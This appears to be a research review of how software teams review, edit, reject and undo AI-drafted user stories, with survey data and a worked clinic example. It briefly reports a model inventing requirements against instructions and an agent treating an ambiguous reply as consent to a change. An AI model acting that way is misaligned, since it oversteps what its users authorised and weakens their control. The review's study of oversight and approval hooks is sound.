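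Both explanations have some support. One of Li and Ren's interviewees thought AI would be more likely to replace human labour if it could respond around the clock and follow a project continuously, which is a complaint about the tools. A developer in *You Shall Not Pass!* would happily let AI take over code review "if it's capable", but still wanted a mandatory human review afterwards. A better model would ease this developer's doubt about capability, but not the wish for human review.

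Some practitioners also avoid AI because they lack permission to use it, and describing their choices as preferences tends to hide this. For example, someone whose employer forbids pasting customer interviews into a chatbot may have to do elicitation by hand, whatever they prefer. Ethical and legal concerns were the most frequently reported barrier in Hess and colleagues' survey. In Li and Ren's survey, eight of 19 comments about avoiding AI cited confidentiality or company policy.

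*You Shall Not Pass!* was published in July 2026, but it seems to be further evidence about the tools of 2025. Its 448 developers appear to belong to the sample of 860 surveyed in July 2025 for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), since both papers report the same numbers of invitations and valid responses.

Li and Ren's survey answers date from April and May 2026. AI-only work accounted for 1.5% to 4.6% of the selections for each task, compared with 4% to 8% for AI acting alone a year earlier. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is no sign of a surge. Practitioners could still have moved from using AI to fix grammar to having it write whole drafts under supervision. The 2025 survey could not distinguish the two because it had no category for AI-led work, so both groups would probably have chosen "AI assists".

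*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, early 2026) is a smaller study based on interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 people about AI tools for checking requirements against the EU's AI Act. Participants thought the tools were promising for matching legal obligations to requirements and for organising evidence, but they too had strong concerns about full automation. The survey was too small to establish a trend.

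The best evidence of a shift toward delegation comes from users of coding agents, which carry out several steps of work on their own. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these users in August and September 2026 and asked how much autonomy they gave the agent in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For planning, which is close to requirements work, 34% of respondents chose 4 or 5, including 13% who let the agent plan independently. That was the lowest share for any activity, compared with 51% for documentation and 53% for testing. All the respondents had already chosen to use agents, so the 34% can't be compared with the 2025 figures to calculate a rise.

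The autonomy given to AI varied more between developers than between activities. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for about 2%. *You Shall Not Pass!* reports a comparable result. The measured tasks and traits explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and adding stable differences between individuals raised that to 49%. Two product owners who share a backlog may therefore hand AI very different parts of the same job. A developer who picks up a story won't know whether AI corrected its spelling or came up with the requirement unless someone tells them.

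People probably let AI draft more than they did in 2025, while most still want to make the final choices themselves. No study has put the same questions to the same practitioners in both years, so the size of any shift is unknown. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) forecasts that requirements will increasingly instruct software agents instead of guiding human developers. In that case, one AI could pass the clinic's two-minute limit to another with no developer in between to ask where it came from.

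People who delegate more do not seem to make up for it by checking more. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action that an agent may need permission for, such as running a destructive command or reading confidential files. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning more often approved all seven without a close look, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards.

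## How review and approval work in practice

An AI-drafted story may pass up to four reviewers before anyone builds it. The person who prompted the AI reads the draft, the development team discusses it, a customer or future user confirms it, and in some firms an authorised person signs it off. Teams can skip or reorder these steps, and the 26 of 32 adopters who reported reviewing AI suggestions could have had any of them in mind. Each reviewer also works from different material. For the clinic's story about missed cancellations, the differences might look like this:

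| Reviewer | What they see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | The meeting note, the prompt and the draft | What the staff meant but left out of the note |
| Developers | The story and its acceptance criterion in the backlog | The product owner's chat with the AI |
| Receptionist | The story, or a mock-up of the screen | Which details came from the AI |
| Authorised approver | The story and a request to approve it | What the earlier reviewers compared it with |

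Requirements review can be informal even where people spend a lot of time on it. *ImReq* (2026), which presents a tool for improving requirements, reports on ten practitioners, mainly from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand. Five spent more than five hours per project reviewing requirements, but none used a formal checklist, standard or tool. Ten people are too few to generalise from.

### Eight product owners at XITASO

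Steghöfer, who interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, gives the most detailed account of the first two steps. The firm has about 240 employees and builds custom software, mostly for makers of machinery and medical devices. A typical team has around seven people, including one product owner, and works for one customer at a time. AI drafts therefore reach everyone else through the product owner, who usually has no colleague in the same role to check them.

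The eight used an in-house chatbot and seven commercial tools:

| Tool | Product owners | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| In-house chatbot | 8 | Refining stories and trying out ideas, mostly from pasted text |
| Product Copilot | 5 | Writing and refining backlog items in Jira |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | Office documents, and some backlog work |
| TenderZen | 2 | Finding and analysing public tenders |
| Claude Desktop | 2 | Clickable mock-ups of screens |
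| Claude Code | 1 | Working out stories against the source code |
| Curly | 1 | Interviewing stakeholders by voice or text |
| Rovo | 1 | Finding past projects to cite in a bid |

Seven of the eight used AI for backlog refinement, which includes splitting large items, finding duplicates, adding acceptance criteria and pointing out gaps. They still set priorities and estimated effort by hand, because the tools did neither reliably.

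### The first reading

The product owner is the only reviewer who has the source, the prompt and the draft, so invented details are easiest to spot during the product owner's review. At XITASO, this review varied widely. One product owner had uploaded a generated story without checking it. Another reviewed every generated story and revised it where necessary. A third caught a story that made users register at every login.

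That last mistake was easy to recognise, since anyone who has used a website knows that people register once. Many faults are less obvious. In *Adoption of Large Language Models in Scrum Management* (2026), Brazilian practitioners of Scrum, a widely used agile method, reported that they often got output that was nearly correct but flawed. The clinic's two-minute limit is a fault of this sort. The product owner can see from the meeting note that the limit is unsupported, but has to ask someone who knows whether two minutes is too slow or needlessly fast.

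The XITASO product owners found Product Copilot most valuable for less experienced colleagues, while experienced product owners often felt they could write a better story themselves. If they are right, the people who rely most on the drafts may also be the least able to correct them.

Some people ask an AI for a second opinion. XITASO's product owners used the chatbot partly as a stand-in for a colleague and prompted it to be critical. A manager at Microsoft told Ulloa and colleagues that they had built an agent to check documents for brevity and clarity, and had asked staff to use it before submitting work for the manager's review. This can save a reviewer from tidying up prose, but the clinic's story was already brief and clear, and an AI would need the meeting note to notice that the time limit had no source. AI help also doesn't necessarily improve human inspection. *Human-AI Collaboration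 in Requirements Engineering* (2026), an experiment on requirements inspection, reports a negative effect.

A better-designed screen may do more. The prototype in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) shows criteria from several models side by side, along with the project material retrieved for them. The reviewer accepts, edits or regenerates the criteria and must then explicitly finalise the result. At the clinic, the reviewer would see a one-line note beside a detailed criterion, and the mismatch would be hard to overlook. Comparing the models' criteria is less reassuring than it seems, because models learn from similar text and three of them could each propose a time limit that nobody at the clinic had requested.

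Careful reading gets harder when drafts arrive in bulk. One XITASO product owner used Product Copilot to turn a spreadsheet into a backlog in two hours instead of eight. Someone who receives dozens of plausible stories at once will be tempted to skim them. In a survey of developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, 92% of those with a firm view wanted to adopt a guideline that AI should deliver work in self-contained pieces a person can review.

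### What the developers receive

Agile teams usually discuss upcoming stories in a refinement meeting, where developers ask questions, suggest changes and estimate the work. Developers are good at finding practical obstacles. In the clinic example, they might ask which phone should get the message, or whether the booking system records a cancellation straight away. They can work out whether two minutes is feasible, but they know no more than the product owner about whether the receptionist needs it.

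The unchecked story at XITASO reached a developer, who reacted badly to its highly technical description. This was a kind of review, but it came late and took up the developer's time because the product owner had skipped the check. Another product owner described a developer who objected to every ticket involving AI, "purely based on emotion, no rational arguments". Steghöfer treats such resistance as something firms must plan for. However, he interviewed only product owners, so the developers' side is missing, and a developer who expects unread drafts has a rational reason to dislike them.

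Improvements attracted less attention than faults. One product owner thought Product Copilot's numbered acceptance criteria were very important, but said most developers did not necessarily notice the difference. The product owner who reviewed every story had received no specific feedback on them from developers. Steghöfer suggests that product owners may be putting too much effort into improvements that developers barely notice. That may be true of numbering, which is mostly a matter of format. The lack of feedback on the reviewed stories is weaker evidence, because the product owner had already corrected them and developers may have had nothing left to complain about. Steghöfer also coded the interviews alone, using Claude models to flag inconsistencies, but he sent the product owners his summaries and findings to check.

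His more worrying finding is that all the tools he observed were built for one person talking to an AI, so the rest of the team misses the conversation that produces the story. Suppose the clinic's product owner asks the assistant whether a cancelled slot could simply change colour on the booking screen. The assistant replies that a receptionist who is away from the desk would miss it, and proposes a text message. The product owner agrees and copies the finished story into Jira. The developers can see that the story calls for a text message, but not that the product owner considered a colour change, or that the choice depends on a guess about how often receptionists leave the desk. If they then decide in the meeting to use the booking screen after all, the product owner has to give the assistant that decision and the reasons for it. The product owner also has to explain the reasoning from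 the chat to the team.

When people work out a story together, they explain their reasoning to each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) quotes a participant who found this lacking in an AI workflow. The participant said a requirements engineer "usually questions assumptions, asks why, and explores alternative solutions". A product owner can have that exchange with a chatbot, but then only the product owner learns from it.

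Steghöfer calls the result cognitive debt, a term from Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. The problem existed before AI. No single developer has ever needed to understand a whole system, but a team needs enough common understanding to change the software safely and coordinate the work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) similarly defines the debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. By this standard, the clinic's developers need to know why the story specifies a text message, though they needn't read the whole chat. Without the reason, they cannot sensibly decide what should happen when the phone is switched off. The lost reasons also cause trouble later, when someone consults the project's records.

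How far this has gone at XITASO is unclear. Steghöfer concludes that developers no longer help shape the requirements that one product owner works out with Claude Code. Another product owner said that AI helped clarify many ideas that would otherwise have come up only in refinement, which could mean better preparation or less discussion. A third described writing stories in conversation with Product Copilot, but said that the number of refinement rounds had not changed. Steghöfer's interviews give a convincing account of how a team could lose the reasoning behind its requirements, but they don't measure how much has been lost, because he did not test what the developers understood.

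One remedy is to use the AI during the meeting. Most development teams in *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?* (2026) preferred to use a backlog generator during refinement, where it could help them find missing items. Everyone present can then see what the AI proposed and hear why the team rejected any of its suggestions. Two of the teams feared that using AI too early could bias the initial requirements, which is a reason to discuss the clinic's problem before asking for a draft.

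### Asking the customer

Only the people who have the problem can say whether a user story describes it correctly, but they often find a finished story hard to judge because it is written for developers. Three XITASO product owners used AI to make clickable mock-ups that they could change during a discussion with the customer. A receptionist who tries one may notice at once that an alert covers the appointment list, but won't be able to tell from the mock-up which parts of the design the AI made up.

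In an experiment for *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own requirements with AI rewrites, making 130 comparisons. On average, they rated the rewrites higher for readability, lack of ambiguity, reasoning and how well they matched what the person had meant. In 43% of the comparisons, they said the AI had correctly added something they had not mentioned, and in 35% they said the rewrite improved their understanding of the requirement.

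This is good evidence that people welcome some of the AI's additions, and that the additions are worth showing to the person concerned. It is weaker evidence that the additions are needed. People may recognise a need they had forgotten, or they may accept a sensible suggestion because agreeing is easy, and their ratings look the same either way. Most receptionists would probably say yes to a text message within two minutes of a cancellation. If the product owner instead asks the receptionist how soon they need to know, the receptionist has to supply the figure, and might answer that any time before lunch is fine.

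Customers also have limited time. One XITASO product owner said product owners can now produce requirements faster, but "the feedback cycle with the customer cannot be accelerated at will". Another depended on an outside design company that was hard to reach and had little understanding of how the app worked. If the clinic's manager has half an hour a week for questions, they can go through a handful of stories properly, while an assistant can draft forty in that week. The team must then either wait or start building stories that nobody at the clinic has confirmed, and Steghöfer warns that this could commit a team to the wrong requirements faster than before.

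### When someone has to sign

In many agile teams the product owner's acceptance is the only approval a story gets, but some firms require more. Neumann, Bischof and colleagues interviewed 17 people at three German organisations in spring 2025 for *Between Policy and Practice* (2026). One organisation was a software company of about 150 people, given the pseudonym Gray Matter Technologies. Under its AI guideline, staff may use AI-generated content only after two independent, authorised people have reviewed it and approved it by email.

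Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable because two reviews of every generated snippet would bring work to a standstill. They don't report how often staff followed it, but their other findings give reason to doubt that staff did so consistently. ChatGPT was the most used AI tool at the company even though the company had not approved it. Anyone who drafted a story with ChatGPT would have to reveal using an unapproved tool to ask for the two approvals.

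Even if everyone complied, the second signature might add little. Suppose two approvers receive the clinic's story by email, find it clear and testable, and approve it. They are independent of each other, but neither has the meeting note, so both will miss the same invented details. Sending the note to one of them would probably help more than adding a third approver.

Sign-off is more useful when reviewers answer a specific question they are qualified to judge. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends treating AI-generated requirements as drafts that people who know the field must systematically review and approve. The clinic's data protection officer, for example, only has to decide whether a patient's name may appear on a receptionist's phone, rather than judge the whole user story.

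Some of the developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' second survey described approving a design before letting AI turn it into work items. One early approval then replaces many later ones, although someone still has to check that the items match the design. Of the developers surveyed who had a firm view, 84% wanted to adopt a guideline that forbids AI to finalise consequential planning decisions, including inferring unstated requirements. The clinic's assistant inferred such a requirement when it turned a complaint into a request for an alert.

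### What review costs

Practitioners say AI saves them time, but reviewing its output uses some of that time up. Respondents to the survey by Hess and colleagues complained about proofreading but still named time savings as the main benefit in elicitation. In analysis, they said AI took up time largely because its output needed review. They mentioned the review burden less often in validation, where fewer of them had used AI and fewer left comments. These are comments rather than timings, so they don't measure how much time AI saved after review.

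The survey of Microsoft product managers shows a similar tension. Among those without staff, 81% agreed that generative AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% reported both. The effort of reviewing AI output may explain this. They may also have used the saved time to do more work, or to do better work, as 72% said AI improved the quality of their work.

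Some of the time saved also comes from shifting work onto colleagues. One Microsoft product manager had worked with colleagues who "very clearly used GenAI without revising", and spent a lot of effort improving their contributions. The unchecked story at XITASO similarly made extra work for a developer. Someone who passes on a raw draft can truthfully report saving time, and the extra work is recorded only if the person who received the draft is asked too. Surveys of individuals' own time savings will therefore tend to overstate what the team gains.

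*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) reports the actual hours spent on 15 technical specifications for connecting business systems. AI reduced the writing effort by 62%, from 793 to 300 person-hours. Savings on individual documents ranged from 50% to 72.5% and were smallest for the most complex one. The total leaves out the work of developing the prompts and examples beforehand, so a firm starting from nothing would save less at first. The study measured accuracy as the share of generated content that reviewers accepted without correction. A careless reviewer would spend fewer hours and accept more of the text, which would make both the time savings and the accuracy look better.

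At XITASO, TenderZen cut the time for evaluating a tender from four hours to 30 minutes. However, one of the two product owners who used it said its analyses were harder to verify because they did not refer to the original documents. Reviewers may have to spend some of the saved time searching for the relevant passages, and if they skip that search, the analysis goes unverified.

Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, calls the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating AI output the "oversight burden", and argues that using AI takes more time overall once this burden exceeds the time saved in drafting. The column relies on eight sources, seven of them blogs and similar practitioner writing, and mostly concerns code. The arithmetic is still sound, and it applies to the clinic. If writing the story by hand takes 20 minutes, and prompting the AI and reading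 the result takes three, a product owner who then spends 15 minutes on the phone to reception saves only two minutes.

That comparison is unfair to AI drafting, though, because a product owner who wrote the story by hand should also have phoned reception. AI drafting adds the time needed to find and question details that a human author would not have included. This may take a minute for a short user story drafted from a short note. It takes much longer for a backlog generated from a long specification, so Gəruslu recommends making small, well-defined requests and setting aside a fixed amount of time for review.

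### How often people say they verify

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people about their use of ChatGPT in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The respondents were general users rather than requirements engineers, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email. About a quarter were students, and two thirds had the free version.

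The percentages can't be applied to software teams, where a wrong answer may waste weeks of colleagues' work. They also can't be compared with the 81% of adopters who reported review, because that figure doesn't show how often people check. General users resemble Li and Ren's practitioners in how they decide what to check. A quarter of the general users described adjusting their checks to the consequences of an error, and some verified an answer only when it seemed wrong or unclear.

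Ryser and colleagues also found that some respondents claimed to verify everything but elsewhere in the survey admitted to relying uncritically on AI-written summaries. They may not have thought a summary could be false, since they had supplied the source text themselves. A product owner who pastes in a meeting note and gets back a user story could easily make the same assumption.

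## How people correct, reject and reverse AI drafts

A reviewer who finds a fault in an AI draft can correct the fault, reject the draft or ask the AI for another. If the team has already accepted the draft, someone can reverse the acceptance. A team can also rule in advance that AI may not make certain decisions. Each of these is an override if the person's decision stands.

| Form of override | At the clinic |
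|---|---|
| Editing | The product owner replaces the text message with a notice on the booking screen |
| Rejecting | The product owner deletes the story and goes back to the meeting note |
| Regenerating | The product owner tells the assistant that reception is unstaffed at lunchtime and asks for a new draft |
| Undoing | The team withdraws the story after developers have started work on it |
| Reserving | The team decides that only clinic staff may set time limits |

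### Editing and rejecting

A person editing a draft needs permission to change the text and must know what to write instead, or ask someone who does. Rejecting a draft takes less knowledge, because the person only has to see that something is wrong. Rejection is also easier when there is an earlier version to return to. *ImReq* shows each original requirement beside the AI's rewrite, highlights the differences and lets the user choose which version to keep.

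The tool also scores how similar the two versions are in wording and meaning. Its developers warn that a high score does not rule out an added negation or a changed number. "Reception must see the patient's name" and "Reception must not see the patient's name" share almost all their words, so the highlighting is more useful than the score for catching such changes. In a blind test, ten practitioners ranked three versions of each of ten requirements, and the original came first in only one of the 100 rankings. But the requirements came from a public collection, so the practitioners could judge how well each version read but not whether it said what its author wanted.

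Bulk generation makes it harder to reject individual items. In Atlassian's Rovo assistant, one click on "Create all" accepts a whole set of work items, but someone who wants to reject four of them must first find them. People may also accept text because it is already there. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that participants readily accepted text they only loosely agreed with, possibly because accepting took the least effort. Some participants rejected suggestions that contradicted their own experience. A receptionist could reject the text message on those grounds, but a product owner who has never worked at a reception desk lacks that experience.

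Authority and deadlines also affect whether people correct a draft. A developer may see that the two-minute limit makes no sense but have no right to change the story. The developer then has to raise it with the product owner and wait for an answer. If a release is due on Friday, it may be quicker to build what the story says.

### Asking for another draft

Regenerating a draft works best when the AI lacked information that the reviewer can supply. Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues (*Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, 2025) sorted 50 AI-generated test cases at an automotive software company by what it took to fix them. The tests automatically check whether software behaves as its acceptance scenarios require.

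| What the test case needed | Cases (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| A fix of under one line and two minutes | 4 |
| Regenerating with more context | 12 |
| Discarding, because repair was not worth the effort | 4 |

The researchers made these judgements themselves, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo, so the proportions are a poor guide to current tools. Still, their sorting suggests that it is sensible to edit small faults, regenerate when context is missing, and start again when repair would take longer.

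Regenerating a draft without new information helps much less. Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, ran three models 30 times each on documents from the consulting company Fincons and kept the user stories that recurred most. Some stories written by the company's analysts appeared in none of the three models' sets. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the documents, because analysts often know things nobody has written down. At the clinic, regenerating the draft might change two minutes to five, but it could not reveal when reception needs to know.

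A new draft can change parts that were right, so the reviewer has to read all of it again. A reviewer in a hurry may check only the part they complained about.

### Undoing accepted work

Undoing an accepted story is easy while it is only text and the tool keeps earlier versions, but it gets harder once other people have built on it. Suppose the clinic's developers have connected the booking system to a text-message service and testers have written tests for it. Deleting the story then leaves the code and tests in place, and nobody can recall a message that has already shown a patient's name to a bystander. To undo a batch, someone must also know which items were in it and what people have changed since.

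The developers in the second survey by Choudhuri and colleagues wanted to be able to undo what AI does. Of the 258 participants, 158 rated seven guidelines for design and planning, a category that includes requirements engineering. The reported percentages exclude people who were unsure.

| Guideline for AI's role | Applies to my work | I want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information, name its sources and flag inconsistencies | 94% | 95% |
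| Explore design alternatives and keep track of where decisions came from | 95% | 95% |
| Turn reviewed designs into further artefacts that people can trace back | 92% | 94% |
| Inform plans, schedules and staffing, and disclose assumptions | 78% | 79% |
| Automate routine work items, with every change easy to review and undo | 95% | 92% |
| Never make or finalise consequential decisions, such as inferring unstated requirements | 92% | 84% |
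| Have only a limited role in strategy, stakeholder alignment and human relationships | 71% | 71% |

Most of the guidelines combine several ideas, and the researchers told participants to agree only if they agreed with every part. Developers who wanted to be able to undo AI's changes but did not want AI creating work items should therefore have answered no to the fifth guideline, so the 92% may understate how many want to be able to undo changes.

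### Decisions kept from AI

The sixth guideline also covers architecture, business logic and the automatic assignment of tasks. A developer who would let AI assign tasks but never infer a requirement should have rejected the guideline. So the 84% is not an exact measure of opposition to inferred requirements either.

Some developers disagree with the principle. More developers thought the guideline applied to their work than wanted to adopt it, so irrelevance cannot explain all the refusals. One developer at Microsoft said that "logistical decisions can be made by AI much better" and valued people's creative work more. Another wanted AI to decide when to ask for clarification based on risk, because constant questions interrupt work. A third, discussing quality checks, doubted that people could keep up with AI's output and wanted good automated evaluations to decide what passes.

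Developers who supported the guideline described having AI list its assumptions and the alternatives it had rejected, then wait for confirmation. For the clinic, the assistant might write, "I assumed a two-minute limit. Is that right?" The product owner could then confirm or correct the limit before it became part of the story. But the model can only list assumptions it detects. The model in LENS inferred requests even when told not to, so the list would probably omit some assumptions.

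One developer, speaking about development work, wanted human approval "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as just before an agent writes to the backlog, and can block the action until someone approves it. A prompt only tells the model to wait. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe an agent that took their ambiguous reply as consent to a change, which they later told it to reverse. A hook could have required explicit approval before the agent made the change.

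Hooks are better suited to controlling actions than the content of requirements. A hook could stop the clinic's assistant from adding a story without approval, but it would not detect that the two-minute limit came from the AI. If the product owner approves the story without noticing the limit, the AI will have set the requirement even though a person formally approved it.

The ratings measure developers' preferences rather than their behavior. A developer can want reversible changes while using a tool with no undo function, or want to keep requirements decisions from AI while approving the user stories it writes without reading them. The 158 participants had selected design and planning as work they had recently done, but for some that may have meant system design without any requirements work.

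### Permission without use

Of the 32 adopters, 23 reported that people were allowed to correct or override AI. This permission matters only when someone notices a fault, decides it is worth fixing and finds the time.

People can also override an AI draft without permission, by leaving parts of it undone. *Splitting User Stories Into Tasks with AI* (Pavlič, Bernsteiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2024 experiment with computer science students. Six teams had to use GitLab Duo, an AI assistant, to split user stories into development tasks. They could refine their prompts but not override the resulting lists. When they wrote the software, they carried out only 59% of the tasks on average, while seven teams that wrote their own lists carried out all of theirs.

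The students left 41% of the tasks undone, in effect rejecting them. Some of these tasks may still have been worthwhile, because the AI's lists included tests and documentation that a team short of time might skip anyway. But anyone who looked only at the lists would have thought the teams had accepted everything. A ban on editing can therefore hide disagreement and leave the written plan inaccurate.

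### How much people change

There is little field data on how much of their AI-drafted requirements people change, and the available figures measure different things. The closest study is *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 21 people who write specifications for coding agents and examined 266 public software repositories. Nearly all interviewees said that agents drafted the specifications while people supplied the intent and reviewed the result. However, most of those who used such tools rather than built them read the specifications only in part or had other AI agents review them.

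In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one commit, meaning that the project's history contained a single saved version. This figure doesn't establish how much people corrected the files, because a commit doesn't show what someone changed beforehand. A developer could rewrite half a draft before committing it for the first time. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, also writes a new file for each proposed change to the software, and teams have little reason to revise that file once the change is complete.

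Rejections were frequent in *How Well Can AI Generate Backlogs from App Mockups?*, where GPT-4o wrote backlog items from pictures of app screens for seven projects. The researchers showed each team the items that matched nothing in its real backlog and asked whether to keep them, keep them with changes or discard them. On average, teams kept 4% to 9% of these user stories and scenarios, and 7% to 26% of these tasks. Unmatched items made up 51% to 61% of the generated stories and scenarios, so the teams would have discarded roughly half of the total.

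That figure is probably too high for ordinary work. The model worked only from pictures, and the researchers counted duplicates as unmatched. The teams also had a real backlog to compare the items with, which made unneeded ones easier to spot, while the clinic's product owner has only one line from a meeting.

In a study by Pasquale and colleagues, two researchers scored user stories on five qualities, such as clear language, and counted a story as rejected if it failed any of them. The "rejection rate" was 20% for GPT-4's stories (four of 20) and about 16% for those by human analysts (three of 19), a tiny difference. Nobody at Fincons had rejected the stories. The one analyst interviewed for the study said that GPT-4's drafts needed refinement and that using them could save 10% to 15% of the drafting time.

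Satisfaction ratings don't measure how often people change AI drafts. Ferreira and colleagues also offered staff at the automotive company a tool that drafted acceptance scenarios from user stories. Staff used it 166 times, and 62 of their 65 responses called the result useful. A scenario can be useful because it reminds someone of a forgotten error screen, even if that person then rewrites it. Li and Ren asked practitioners how much they usually revise, but general estimates from memory cannot show which drafts people changed or why.

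Studies of programming have better records of how people change AI drafts. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers mostly kept AI's code with few changes or deleted it entirely, and abandoned 31% of its suggestions within 15 minutes. Of the edits it recorded, 56% changed what the code did. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), every developer asked said they had to modify AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour with AI before discarding all of its changes.

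These rates may not carry over to requirements. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, which gives developers an early warning that they don't get from a faulty user story.

The prototype in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* could supply some of the missing data, because it logs when reviewers accept, edit or regenerate criteria. Its developers plan to study how often each happens. They will need to count individual criteria as well as final decisions, because the prototype records a reviewer who keeps only three of ten criteria, unchanged, as having accepted the result.

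### What an override rate can show

Even an exact count of overrides would not show how well a team catches faults. Suppose that a share p of the AI's drafts is faulty, and reviewers detect and override a share d of those faulty drafts. They also raise false alarms, overriding a share f of the drafts that were sound. The overrides of faulty drafts make up pd of all drafts, and the false alarms make up (1 − p)f. The override rate r is the sum:

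r = pd + (1 − p)f

The faulty drafts that reviewers miss make up p(1 − d) of all drafts, and the team accepts a share 1 − r. The share of faulty drafts among those accepted is therefore:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − r)

Two hypothetical teams show how little we can learn from the override rate. Each receives 1,000 drafts. The first team has p = 0.15, d = 0.60 and f = 0.05, and the second has p = 0.40, d = 0.25 and f = 0.054.

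| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 150 | 400 |
| Faulty drafts overridden | 90 | 100 |
| Sound drafts overridden | 43 | 32 |
| Override rate | 13% | 13% |
| Faulty drafts accepted | 60 | 300 |
| Faulty share of accepted drafts | 7% | 35% |

A manager who saw only the 13% could not tell these teams apart. The second team's reviewers miss three quarters of the faulty drafts they receive, but they receive so many that they still override slightly more faulty drafts than the first team's reviewers do.

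Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the first team's rate falls to about 7%, the AI may have improved. If only 4% of its drafts are now faulty, fewer than 2% of the accepted drafts have faults. But the AI may be no better, and the reviewers may have become careless, detecting 20% of faulty drafts instead of 60%. In that case, about 13% of the accepted drafts would be faulty.

The calculation also assumes that an override removes every fault. If the clinic's product owner replaces the text message but keeps the two-minute limit, the story counts as overridden but is still wrong. Teams that mostly edit drafts may therefore have more faults in their backlogs than the formula predicts.

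A team can separate the possibilities by comparing a random sample of its accepted drafts with their sources. If the first team found that 7% were faulty, it could estimate that reviewers had missed faults in about 60 of the 867 drafts they accepted. Reviewers had also removed real faults in 90 overrides, so they would have caught 60% of about 150 faulty drafts. For the clinic's story, the second check would also require a call to reception.

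## How accuracy is checked and how many faults get through

Of the 32 adopters, 22 said they checked AI-generated requirements for accuracy, but their answers don't show what they compared the requirements with. Each comparison can find only some kinds of fault. In the clinic's story, a receptionist gets a text message with the patient's name within two minutes of a cancellation. A reviewer could compare that story with any of these:

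| Compared with | What the check could find at the clinic | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The source (the meeting note) | Nobody asked for a text message or a time limit | Needs that the staff left out of the note |
| Domain rules (privacy law, clinic policy) | The patient's name may not belong on a phone | Whether anyone needs the message |
| The existing system (the booking software) | Cancellations may arrive only in an hourly batch | Whether two minutes matters to reception |
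| Quality criteria for requirements | Vague words, or two requirements in one sentence | An invented detail that is clear and measurable |

To find inventions such as the two minutes, a reviewer has to look in the note for each detail of the story. To find omissions, the reviewer also has to look in the draft for each point of the note. The two texts seldom match one to one. When Pasquale and colleagues compared AI stories with those of the analysts at Fincons, one GPT-3 story covered two of the analysts' stories. In another case, six GPT-4 stories corresponded to a single analyst's story, with more detail about the search filters and who was searching. A reviewer would have to trace that extra detail story by story.

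Links to the source make checking quicker, but the reviewer still has to read the passage. The LENS system attached genuine passages to its false user stories, so the reviewer should check whether the speaker requested the feature or only mentioned the subject.

Domain rules need more interpretation. For example, a privacy rule may forbid showing patient data to outsiders, but to apply it, someone has to know whether receptionists leave their phones on the counter where outsiders could see them.

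An existing system is a good standard for checking AI-written requirements that describe it. The evaluators for *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* caught the seven invented features by following links from the requirements to the code. Only one of the seven was in the requirements for Mattermost, whose code may have given the model clearer evidence because many developers had reviewed it over the years. The clinic's alert doesn't exist yet, so reviewers can use the booking software to check whether the alert is feasible, but not whether anyone wants it.

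AI can also help a reviewer find the material to check against. Dąbrowski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 nine goals of the Rust programming language project, together with the matching entries in its issue tracker. The models looked for related messages in discussions totalling 80,642 messages. People judged 53% to 91% of the top five suggestions to be related, depending on the model, prompt and starting document. Some links looked plausible until someone read the surrounding discussion. Nobody knew how many related messages existed, so the study couldn't measure how many the models had missed.

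### A well-formed invention

Checking a story against quality criteria is the easiest check, because the reviewer can often work from the story alone. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists nine characteristics of a good requirement, and the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) uses the same nine names.

Suppose the clinic's product owner has already removed the two most obvious problems, the text message and the patient's name. The story now reads: *As a receptionist, I want an alert within two minutes of a cancellation, so that I can offer the slot to another patient.* The questions below follow the summary of the standard in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024).

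| Characteristic | Question | Result for the revised story |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Does it allow only one reading? | Passes |
| Singular | Does it define only one thing? | Passes |
| Verifiable | Can someone prove that the system meets it? | Passes, because a tester can time the alert |
| Conforming | Does it follow the template? | Passes |
| Complete | Does it contain what a reader needs to understand it? | Passes |
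| Appropriate | Does it avoid implementation details? | Passes, now that the text message is gone |
| Feasible | Can the team build it? | Depends on the booking software |
| Necessary | Would something be lacking without it? | Depends on the reception staff |
| Correct | Does it represent the need accurately? | Fails, because the note contains no time limit |

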